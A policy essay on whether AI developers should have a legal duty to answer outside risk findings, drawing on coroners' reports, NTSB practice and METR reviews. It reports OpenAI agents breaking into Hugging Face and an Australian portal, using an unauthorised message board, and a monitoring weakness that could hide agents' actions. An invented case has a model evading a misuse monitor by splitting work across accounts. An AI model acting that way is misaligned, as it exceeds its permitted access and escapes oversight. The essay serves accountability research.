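Mok's 57% is a reasonable estimate of follow-through without the duty. Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise to 67%. With the usual allowances, a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is, the number needed in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is follow-through without the duty and p₂ is follow-through with it. Putting in 0.57 and 0.67 gives 7.85 × (0.2451 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.01, or 366 recommendations in each group.

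That sample size assumes every recommendation is independent, but those sent to the same organisation tend to succeed or fail together. If each organisation received about six, and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, the trial would need 1 + (5 × 0.2) = 2 times as many recommendations, or 1,464 sent to about 244 organisations. The correlation is a guess, and the researchers should revise it after the first year.

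New Zealand is about the right size. Its coroners made 1,644 recommendations in the five years to June 2012, to 237 identifiable recipients.

| Rise in follow-through to detect | Recommendations per group, if independent | Total, allowing for clustering | Years at New Zealand's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,510 | 6,040 | 18 |
| 10 points | 366 | 1,464 | 4.5 |
| 15 points | 156 | 624 | 1.9 |
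| 20 points | 83 | 332 | 1 |

The totals for short trials are slightly too high because each organisation would receive fewer than six recommendations, and the total for an 18-year trial is too low because each would receive more than six. Nobody will run an 18-year trial, so a trial in a single country of this size can't reliably detect a gain of five points.

Ten points is also a sensible threshold given the cost of replies. In Victoria, most replies cost less than 20,000 Australian dollars, and the average reply covered 1.8 recommendations. A ten-point gain would therefore usually cost less than about 110,000 dollars for each additional action. A government might accept that cost for a new alarm system, but probably not for another staff training course, so the inspectors should record what kind of action each organisation took.

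The recommendations would take about four and a half years to accumulate, and the last of them would need three more years of follow-up, so the result would take about seven and a half years. The inspectors could publish much sooner how often organisations did what they had promised, by comparing the replies to the first year's recommendations with what inspectors found on site three years later.

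## How AI developers answer risk findings now

The main AI laws in force in December 2026 require developers to report to governments, but not to respond publicly when someone else finds a risk in their systems. Developers still respond to some findings, mostly from reviewers they have invited. These responses can be quick and detailed, but the developer usually decides what the reviewers may examine and often has a say in what they may publish.

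### Who must answer whom

The European Union's AI Act has the most formal system of warnings. A panel of independent scientists can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. An alert must describe the facts and give reasons, so it is a finding in the same sense as an accident investigator's, but the developer does not have to answer it.

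The developer's obligations begin only if the Commission acts. It can request information by a deadline, test the model itself, or require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that ignore a request or give a misleading answer, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A Commission request therefore has far more force than an English coroner's report, but the answer goes to the Commission, which has to protect any trade secrets in it. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish an alert or to explain publicly why it didn't act on one.

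Both European and Californian law rely on safety frameworks, which are companies' own policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they break it, though it is legally unclear what counts as breaking it. This gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a company that responds to a warning by adding a precise promise risks a fine if it later breaks that promise.

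SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish its reasons within 30 days. The developer's own decision, rather than an outsider's warning, triggers this duty to explain.

Under the same law, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but the developer doesn't have to respond. The law requires a reply only to a company's own staff. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for employees whose work includes managing these risks. They must send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. This is a duty to respond to someone else's finding, although only the employee sees the response.

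New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will introduce audits from 2028. Unlike incident reporting, an audit can give a developer new information. The effect of the audits will depend on whether developers have to say what they did about each point the auditor raised. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have had state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices, so a developer that ignored its certifier could have lost its certificate.

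The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and other companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that by signing, it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. An assessor can't enforce that agreement in court.

The duty to respond to an English coroner's report may be the closest thing to a public duty to answer an outsider's finding about AI. A coroner who became concerned about a chatbot while investigating a death could send a report to its developer. In 2022 a coroner sent a Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) report to Meta and Pinterest after the death of the schoolgirl Molly Russell. But the duty arises only after a death, and the only penalty for a company that ignores it is being named on the Chief Coroner's list of non-responders.

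| Who raises the matter | What the developer must do | Who sees the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Nothing, unless the Commission acts on the alert | Nobody |
| European Commission, by a formal request | Supply the information by the deadline or risk a fine | The Commission |
| Employee of a large developer, through California's anonymous channel | Send monthly updates on the investigation and any action | The employee |
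| Member of the public reporting an incident in California | Nothing | Nobody |
| Coroner in England and Wales, after a death | Reply within 56 days | Usually the public |
| Independent researcher | Nothing | Whoever the developer chooses |

### Reviews by invitation

Most of the detailed answers on record went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and reviews developers' safety claims. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download and retrain. The company had retrained a version itself to see whether a malicious person could bring it up to "High", the level of dangerous ability at which its rules require stronger safeguards. It asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check the method before release.

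OpenAI published its answer in the model card, the document released with the model in August 2025. It reported that the reviewers had made 22 recommendations and that it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked urgent. It gave a reason for refusing each of the other three urgent ones. For example, a reviewer had asked it to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, when deciding whether a model was dangerous. OpenAI replied that the test was imperfect but measured something its other tests missed, so dropping it would leave a major gap. Outsiders can examine and dispute that reason. OpenAI did not publish reasons for the eight less urgent recommendations it refused.

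METR (2025) published its own account on 23 October. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches "High". OpenAI's model card lists this recommendation as implemented because the company had clarified the text of its paper. METR counted it as only partly addressed because OpenAI had still not published the criteria. When METR asked again, OpenAI answered that it had internal thresholds, fixed in advance, for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them.

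The totals are also hard to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. METR marked six of its own as urgent, so at most 11 could have been urgent, but OpenAI counted 12. OpenAI may have merged similar recommendations from different reviewers. Neither organisation published the full list with a response to each item, so outsiders cannot check.

OpenAI controlled the review in ways that a recipient of NTSB recommendations cannot. It accepted only recommendations about its tests that it could carry out within 14 business days, with data it could obtain. METR could not comment on whether releasing the model was wise. It also needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and it removed a comparison with an earlier draft at the company's request, though METR said its conclusions did not change. Because OpenAI had already filtered the recommendations for convenience,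 the 53% adoption rate is less impressive than the same rate would be for an independent issuer.

Anthropic's first review by METR went further into the company's reasoning. Anthropic had drafted a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with that conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version had three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original issues.

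Anthropic's most useful answer was a correction. Part of its argument was that the models could not reliably hide their reasoning on complex tasks. That argument is weaker if training has given a model reasons to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that training had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised the report. METR's request led the company to learn something about its own models, and legislators hope a duty to respond will have the same effect.

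METR also recommended that Anthropic record incidents more thoroughly, test whether its models can tell an evaluation from real use, and consider removing discussions of scheming from training data. In its review, METR notes that Anthropic had suggested steps to reduce the training pressure in future models, but records no answer to most of the other recommendations. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out together with METR's review and an internal one, as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's own policy. Publishing them together was generous by industry standards, but it left no later date by which Anthropic would say what it had done about the recommendations.

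In 2026 METR began to publish separate reviews of Anthropic's existing text and the text it expected Anthropic to write. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to bring the public text into line with the later one. It promised another review if the final text changed in ways that affected its opinion. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative when summarising a staff survey about AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised no issue with the presentation of the evidence, because it allowed for the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR still recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed response options.

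Publishing both reviews is a good way to give credit for a promised correction without hiding the original mistake. But the second review is a judgment on a promise, like the NTSB's "open, acceptable response", and someone who reads only that review could think Anthropic had already corrected the public report.

METR has gained more independence in some of its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information for a pilot study of AI agents they use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies had no right to approve the study before publication, although METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The study documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

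### After the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during internal tests of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had seen agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this activity was. Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a monitoring tool had also alerted the company on 27 June. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

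The next day OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report "in the coming weeks". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR then asked all AI companies to change how they handle such incidents by logging them systematically and investigating the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

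OpenAI met part of this request at once by giving two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist access to its premises for a total of six days. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The investigators stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. According to METR's version, reposted by beSpacific (2026), their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or planned remedies. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents had behaved, but could not judge whether OpenAI's response was good enough.

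OpenAI's response contains two firm commitments that a regulator with access to the company's records could check. The company now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. When the most severe alerts go off, the people on call are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The promise of "clearer rules for when to escalate concerns" is harder to assess, because OpenAI gave neither the rules nor a date for them. Its list of remedies does not include publishing a log of incidents or letting outsiders investigate the next one, which were the main things METR had asked for.

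In a separate review, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring system at the company from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. There are good reasons to withhold details of a security flaw, but they don't explain why the public can't know how much is missing. In this respect the terms were worse than those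 of the August investigation.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations to do the work: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Critics quickly said this fell short. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not already on its approved list. It did not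 say whether or when it would provide the access Altman had promised.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi's critical commentary on the programme, quotes Apollo's terms, among others. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, even when it can't reveal the question, and explain how this limits its conclusions. Other reviewers might copy this term. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

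Governments have also obtained answers by other means. ITPro mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government website, the portal for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI reportedly learned of the access in August, told the government on 10 September and answered questions in Parliament on 6 October. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI has to answer the lawsuit or risk losing by default, which makes this the strictest demand for an answer it has faced, although lawyers will write the reply mainly to win the case.

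| Issuer | Finding | What the issuer asked for | Answer | Delay | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, 2025 | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of its open-weight model | 22 changes | OpenAI acted on 11 and explained three refusals | Not stated; the answer came out with the model | Yes, but eight refusals have no published reason |
| METR, 2025 | Weak points in Anthropic's argument about sabotage | More evidence, revisions and further tests | Anthropic revised the report; METR's significant issues fell from six to three | 69 days from first draft to publication | The revisions are, but most remaining recommendations have no recorded answer |
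| METR, May 2026 | Anthropic miscounted a missing survey answer | A correct summary and better surveys | METR expected a correction | Not complete when METR published | Through METR's two reviews |
| METR, July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack | Serious incidents need deeper investigation | Incident logs and independent investigations | OpenAI admitted investigators and listed new controls, without answering each point | 36 days from promising a report to publishing it | Yes |
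| METR and Redwood, October 2026 | Weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring | Repairs, and more transparency in future | OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting production | At most 72 days after the review ended | In summary |
| Australian Parliament, October 2026 | Access to the Medicare portal | An explanation | OpenAI answered questions | 26 days after it told the government | Yes |
| Outside researchers, November 2026 | Assessors' access is narrower than Altman promised | Wider access | OpenAI expected to "deepen these relationships" | Two days | Yes, through the press |

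Every answer that can be dated came within 90 days, the limit American law sets for the Secretary of Transportation to answer safety recommendations. Speed therefore doesn't seem to be the main weakness. However, this record can't include private warnings that companies ignored, and it covers only the two developers that have given reviewers access most often. The more consistent gaps are that companies choose which points to answer and that nobody outside checks whether they have done what they said.

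### Recommendations with no duty attached

AI developers respond much less to critics they haven't invited in. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and made recommendations to each. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and three companies failed.

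Several recommendations recur within the edition. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek received the same three recommendations, word for word, including to publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. The institute asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make the thresholds in their frameworks measurable, and asked Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. A company could easily answer the requests about thresholds with a number or a reason for not giving one.

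A recommendation repeated to a company in consecutive editions would be better evidence of inaction than a repeated coroner's concern, because the addressee would be the same. But the institute's summary lists each company's progress beside its recommendations without marking the repeats. The institute's 34-question survey covers whistleblowing, external testing, internal use of models and safety practices, but has no section on how companies responded to the previous recommendations. The grades are only a rough substitute. Of the eight companies that the institute had also graded in winter 2025, Meta improved, four got worse and three stayed the same. Some of these results could be due to the two indicators added in 2026, and a grade doesn't show whether a company acted on a particular recommendation.

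The five companies that returned the survey also have the five highest scores. Better companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the graders evidence they would otherwise lack, and taking part is one of the indicators. This makes it hard to tell how much of a high score reflects good conduct and how much reflects good documentation, as it was with the Australian agencies that kept better records of coroners' recommendations.

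Some companies have moved away from what the institute recommends. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Stelling and colleagues had earlier found that some safety frameworks grew weaker from one version to the next without a clear justification. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They assessed only what the companies had written, so a company with good practices it hadn't written down would score badly. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the difficulty of the subject can't fully explain the low scores.

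Most frameworks are as vague as the weaker replies to coroners. They use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as outside testing and model security. The companies' record since then is the best evidence of what happens to public promises when nobody follows up. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using public evidence of what each had done by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

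The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. This is probably the least reliable score, because a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it, and some signatories largely don't develop models. For most of the commitments, the companies had never agreed to publish evidence of compliance, so the overall average of 53% measures what they chose to disclose, and their actual conduct could have been better.

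Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House created no mechanism to monitor them or inform the public about them. They recommend that companies publish a report on what they did about each commitment six months after making it. They also want it to be clear whether the companies changed their conduct or had already planned to do the same things.

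## Designing a duty to respond to AI risk findings

Companies now decide largely for themselves how to respond to findings about AI models. Since late 2025, researchers, one AI developer and a member of Congress have proposed rules for these responses.

### The proposals

The most modest proposal is *EvalCards* (2025), a format for reporting the results of AI tests. A developer that used it would provide a form for challenging its claims, name the team responsible for responding, and publish its criteria and timelines for deciding challenges. But the developer would set those timelines and judge the challenges itself.

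*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer would then publish a reply listing the recommendations it intends to adopt, with a plan and timeline, and giving its reasons for declining others. It would also report its progress periodically. The scheme depends on the company's agreement and sets no deadline for the reply.

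The paper is inconsistent about which refusals a developer should explain. In one passage, developers should give reasons only for declining key recommendations, but in the summary they should give reasons for declining any. OpenAI's response on its open-weight model, which explained only its refusals of urgent recommendations, would probably satisfy the first version but not the second.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) asked Congress to require a government evaluation of the most capable models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, for example because it was short of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

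The most detailed scheme is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte (text of 22 July). Its duty to reply would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed evaluator, which would report at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

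The developer would have 14 days to describe in writing what it had done or would do about the evaluator's recommendations. The evaluator would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included the opinion. A developer that broke these rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

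The bill has two gaps. It requires the developer to describe how it will carry out the recommendations, but does not specify what the developer must write if it refuses one. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the evaluator's report, but that section does not require it to publish its own reply.

| Proposal | Whose findings count | What the developer must state | Deadline for the reply | Must it publish the reply? |
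|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Evaluators working inside the company | What it will adopt and when, and why it declines the rest | None | Yes |
| OpenAI | CAISI | How it responded | None | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed evaluators | What it has done or will do | 14 days, or 7 on an urgent track | No |

### An invented case

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 16 March 2027 with an unattended mode, in which the model works on a task for hours without supervision. A licensed evaluator tests whether the model, with its safeguards on, will break into a simulated company network. The developer's misuse monitor stops all 40 attempts when testers use one account, but the model reaches the target server in 14 of 40 attempts when they divide the work among five accounts.

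On 2 March the evaluator sends the developer and the regulator a report with three recommendations:

1. Make the monitor combine the activity of accounts that seem to belong to the same person.
2. Offer unattended mode only to customers whose identity the developer has verified, so that nobody can run a long attack anonymously.
3. Let outside testers repeat the attack on the repaired monitor before release.

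### Which findings qualify

The developer might first argue that it doesn't have to answer because the finding doesn't involve a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A break-in at one company would rarely cause that much harm. A high threshold keeps out trivial complaints and reserves legal penalties for serious matters, but it also encourages developers to spend time disputing the definition.

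In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same name, Khan (2026) describes a discouraging precedent. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

Companies' own danger thresholds are too vague to determine which findings require a reply. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 companies they studied below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. It would be simpler to let the evaluator decide, as Congress does with the NTSB. A developer that considers a finding trivial can explain why in its reply.

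The law must also specify whose findings a company has to answer. Licensed evaluators have the access and skill to produce reliable findings, but academics and ordinary users also discover dangers. A company with millions of users could not carefully answer every outside report within days. Outsiders should be able to send their findings to the regulator or a licensed evaluator, who could reproduce the serious ones and issue them formally.

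There would then be few formal reports. Khan counts roughly five leading developers in the United States, so one report per developer every six months would mean about ten a year, and quarterly reports about twenty.

Each report could still contain too many recommendations. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator can lose its licence if a model it verified proves unsafe, unless it shows that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. An evaluator that recommends everything it can think of is therefore better protected than one that concentrates on the worst problems. To limit this, the law could require evaluators to mark urgent recommendations. Developers would still answer every recommendation, but one sentence would be enough for those not marked urgent.

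Some findings will be wrong. The developer in this case notices by 5 March that one successful attempt used a staff account that the monitor is set up to ignore. The evaluator drops that attempt, leaving 13 successes in 39 attempts.

The U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Energy 30 days to comment on a draft, which would be too long when release is two weeks away. Three days is enough to check facts, though not to argue about conclusions. Charnock and colleagues would also give developers limited time to identify factual errors, but would leave the evaluator in control of the text. If the whole finding is mistaken, the developer could send its own test results, and the evaluator should then withdraw the finding publicly.

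### Who must answer

The developer should answer first, because only the developer can change the monitor. A regulator should answer next, because other companies' monitors may have the same weakness, which only a regulator can deal with, and because a regulator has no commercial stake in the release date. If both had to answer at once, each could wait for the other.

It is better for the regulator to respond only if the developer refuses a recommendation, offers an inadequate substitute or doesn't reply. The regulator would then have to state whether it will use its own powers, and why.

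The FRONTIER Act creates only a partial duty to respond. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must give written reasons for a suspension order, but the referral clause doesn't require the Secretary to answer if they take no action.

The developer's reply also needs to name a person with authority to make the decision. Of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Anthropic described a post similar to a dedicated executive risk officer. A law should therefore require each developer to appoint someone with that authority.

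### How long the developer has

A reply is most useful before release, and the deadlines for coroners' reports and NTSB recommendations are too slow for that.

| Deadline for the reply | Due date | Compared with release on 16 March |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days, on the FRONTIER Act's urgent track | 9 March | 7 days before |
| 14 days, on its ordinary track | 16 March | The same day |
| 56 days, for English coroners' reports | 27 April | 42 days after |
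| 90 days, for NTSB recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation | 31 May | 76 days after |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on an index that combines many tests. It found that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports. If this model took the lead on release and kept it for seven weeks, it would lose the lead on 4 May. A 56-day reply would arrive a week before that date, and a 90-day reply nearly four weeks after it.

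A late reply would still have some use, since people keep using a model after a better one appears, and its successor may have the same monitor. But the reply could not affect the model's release or the period when it was the most capable model available.

Very short deadlines can also produce poor responses. A company with seven days to answer may send a holding letter from its lawyers, or promise a repair that its engineers haven't examined. Some repairs take only hours. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a fault, found by METR, that had left some AI agents unmonitored. But that was one software bug, and the evaluator was working on site. Changing which customers may use a product takes longer.

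The deadline should therefore apply to the developer's decisions, and each repair should have its own date. Three days would be enough to correct factual errors and describe any temporary precautions, and seven days would be enough to answer each recommendation. The form could let the developer answer "not yet decided" once for each recommendation, as long as it gave a date for deciding.

The seven-day limit should apply to dangers that could cause harm before an ordinary reply is due. The FRONTIER Act's urgent track instead applies when new information undermines an earlier assessment, corrective action or statement by the developer. The hypothetical case would qualify if the last assessment had found the monitor adequate. A worse danger found in a developer's first assessment would go on the slower track, unless it was serious enough for an emergency referral.

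### Whether release waits

According to Khan, Anthropic has proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse a release that fails its tests. This would offer the strongest protection against an irreversible mistake, but it is a licensing system, in which the developer could no longer refuse a recommendation and go ahead with the release.

OpenAI's proposal leaves the developer in charge of release. Khan sees value in not putting a single government censor between a company and its customers, but she objects that publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release it concerns, and that lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe. She also points out that letting a developer go ahead when CAISI misses its deadline makes the rule weakest when CAISI is busiest, and she suggests a time-limited extension instead.

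A duty to respond could make release wait for a complete reply, whatever the reply contained. This would give the developer a strong reason to reply quickly, and a seven-day wait would use up at most a seventh of a typical lead. In this case it would use up none, because the reply is due a week before release. The evaluator would gain some power to delay a launch by reporting late, and foreign competitors would not have to wait. The law should therefore allow the evaluator only one short extension, for unfinished tests, while a developer that didn't reply would have to keep waiting.

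Developers should wait longer to release models whose weights anyone can download, until the evaluator has judged the developer's reply. The developer can't repair downloaded copies or, as Khan notes, observe what happens to them.

A rule that covered only public release would also miss dangers that arise in internal tests, as the Hugging Face attack did. The developer should therefore have to respond to findings and take temporary precautions even while it is using the model only internally.

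### The reply

The developer in the invented case sends this reply on 9 March.

> We accept that testers got past our safeguards in 13 of 39 valid attempts by dividing the work among five accounts. We accept Recommendation 1. From 12 March the monitor will combine the activity of linked accounts, and we will repeat the 40 attempts and send you the results by 15 March. We decided on this change in January, before receiving your report. In place of Recommendation 2, we will stop each unattended run by an unverified customer after 30 minutes. The shortest successful attack took 94 minutes. If anyone completes the attack under this limit, we will restrict the mode to verified customers, as you recommend. We refuse Recommendation 3. Giving an outside team access would delay release by about three weeks, and our own team can run the same test. Two rival models already on sale can also carry out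 this attack, so delaying ours would not make anyone safer. The chief safety officer made these decisions on 8 March and is responsible for them.

The developer has answered each recommendation separately, so nobody can mistake the first answer for acceptance of the whole report. The date in the first answer shows that the recommendation has been replaced. The second answer states what result would prove the developer wrong. The third gives two weak reasons, but the evaluator can test both.

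### What the public sees

Publishing the whole report on 2 March, ten days before the repair, would teach attackers to divide their work among accounts. The developer and the evaluator can avoid this with a public summary and a confidential annex. The summary would state that the evaluator had found a serious weakness in the safeguards and made three recommendations, and that the developer had accepted one, proposed an alternative to another and refused the third. The annex, which the regulator would also receive, would contain the method and the account details. Once the repair had passed its tests, the evaluator would publish the method and the success rate. If the repair was still failing, the regulator would have to decide by a fixed date whether to keep the method and the success rate secret.

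Developers could use secrecy to hide embarrassing facts. The FRONTIER Act lets them redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover everything about the monitor. Khan criticises similarly broad wording in OpenAI's proposal, and wants a regulator to hold an unredacted copy and someone to settle disputes. The FRONTIER Act provides for both, but only federal and state officials can ask for a review. That review can take 30 days, in addition to the 30 days the developer is given to publish. The evaluator could provide a faster safeguard by stating whether the redactions affect its conclusions, as Charnock and colleagues recommend.

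Publicity can also discourage candor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that evaluators depend on developers for access to future models, and that fear of a media backlash could lead developers to hide safety information and evaluators to soften criticism. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer must give the evaluator access but also hires it, so the developer could choose a more lenient one next time. Having the regulator assign evaluators would remove most of the pressure on them to be lenient.

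#### Limits on compelled speech

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government's power to make private companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court distinguished reporting a company's existing policies from reporting its opinions about them and its reasons for them. California agreed in 2025 not to enforce the requirement.

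In November 2025, while an appeal was pending, the same court suspended a California law requiring companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. It let a companion law on reporting emissions go ahead. The interim order does not decide the appeal, but it suggests that it may be easier to require companies to report measurements than judgments.

American courts are more tolerant of rules that require purely factual and uncontroversial statements about a company's own products. Most of the invented reply is of this kind, including the repair date, the 30-minute limit and the test results. Requiring a developer to give its reasons for a refusal is harder to defend. The developer could object that the state was forcing it to take a position in a political dispute about AI. The government could answer that the success rate of an attack is more like a crash-test result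 than a definition of hate speech. No court has ruled on a duty like this, so it is hard to predict which argument would win.

A cautious drafter would require the developer to send the regulator only facts, namely whether it will act, what it will do and when. The developer could choose whether to give reasons, but the evaluator would grade an unexplained refusal as unacceptable and the regulator would publish the grade. The published statement would be the regulator's own, and the developer would not have to publish anything. The drawback is that some refusals would have no public explanation.

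The regulator's own reply does not raise this difficulty. Congress could require the Secretary of Transportation to give detailed reasons because the Secretary responds as a government official.

### The grade and the next date

The evaluator grades the reply on 16 March, a week after receiving it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would give a single opinion on whether the developer's actions were adequate overall. That opinion would probably be "no", which would hide that the developer had made a real repair. Grading each answer separately, as the NTSB does, is more informative.

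The first answer is an open, acceptable response. The developer has sent its results on time, and none of its 40 new attempts succeeded. This is encouraging, but 40 attempts can't show that the attack never works. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

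p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 attempts, p is about 7%. The developer would need 299 attempts without a success to bring p below 1%. The evaluator should set the number of attempts before the test, because otherwise the developer could stop as soon as the results looked good.

The second answer is harder to grade. An attacker could start a new run every 30 minutes and give the model its notes from the last one, so four runs might be enough for a 94-minute attack. The evaluator can't tell from the letter whether this would work. The NTSB's grading depends on the Board being able to judge a plan before anyone carries it out, which is often reasonable for a lock or a training course. For AI safeguards, adding a grade of "open, unproven", with a test date, would help.

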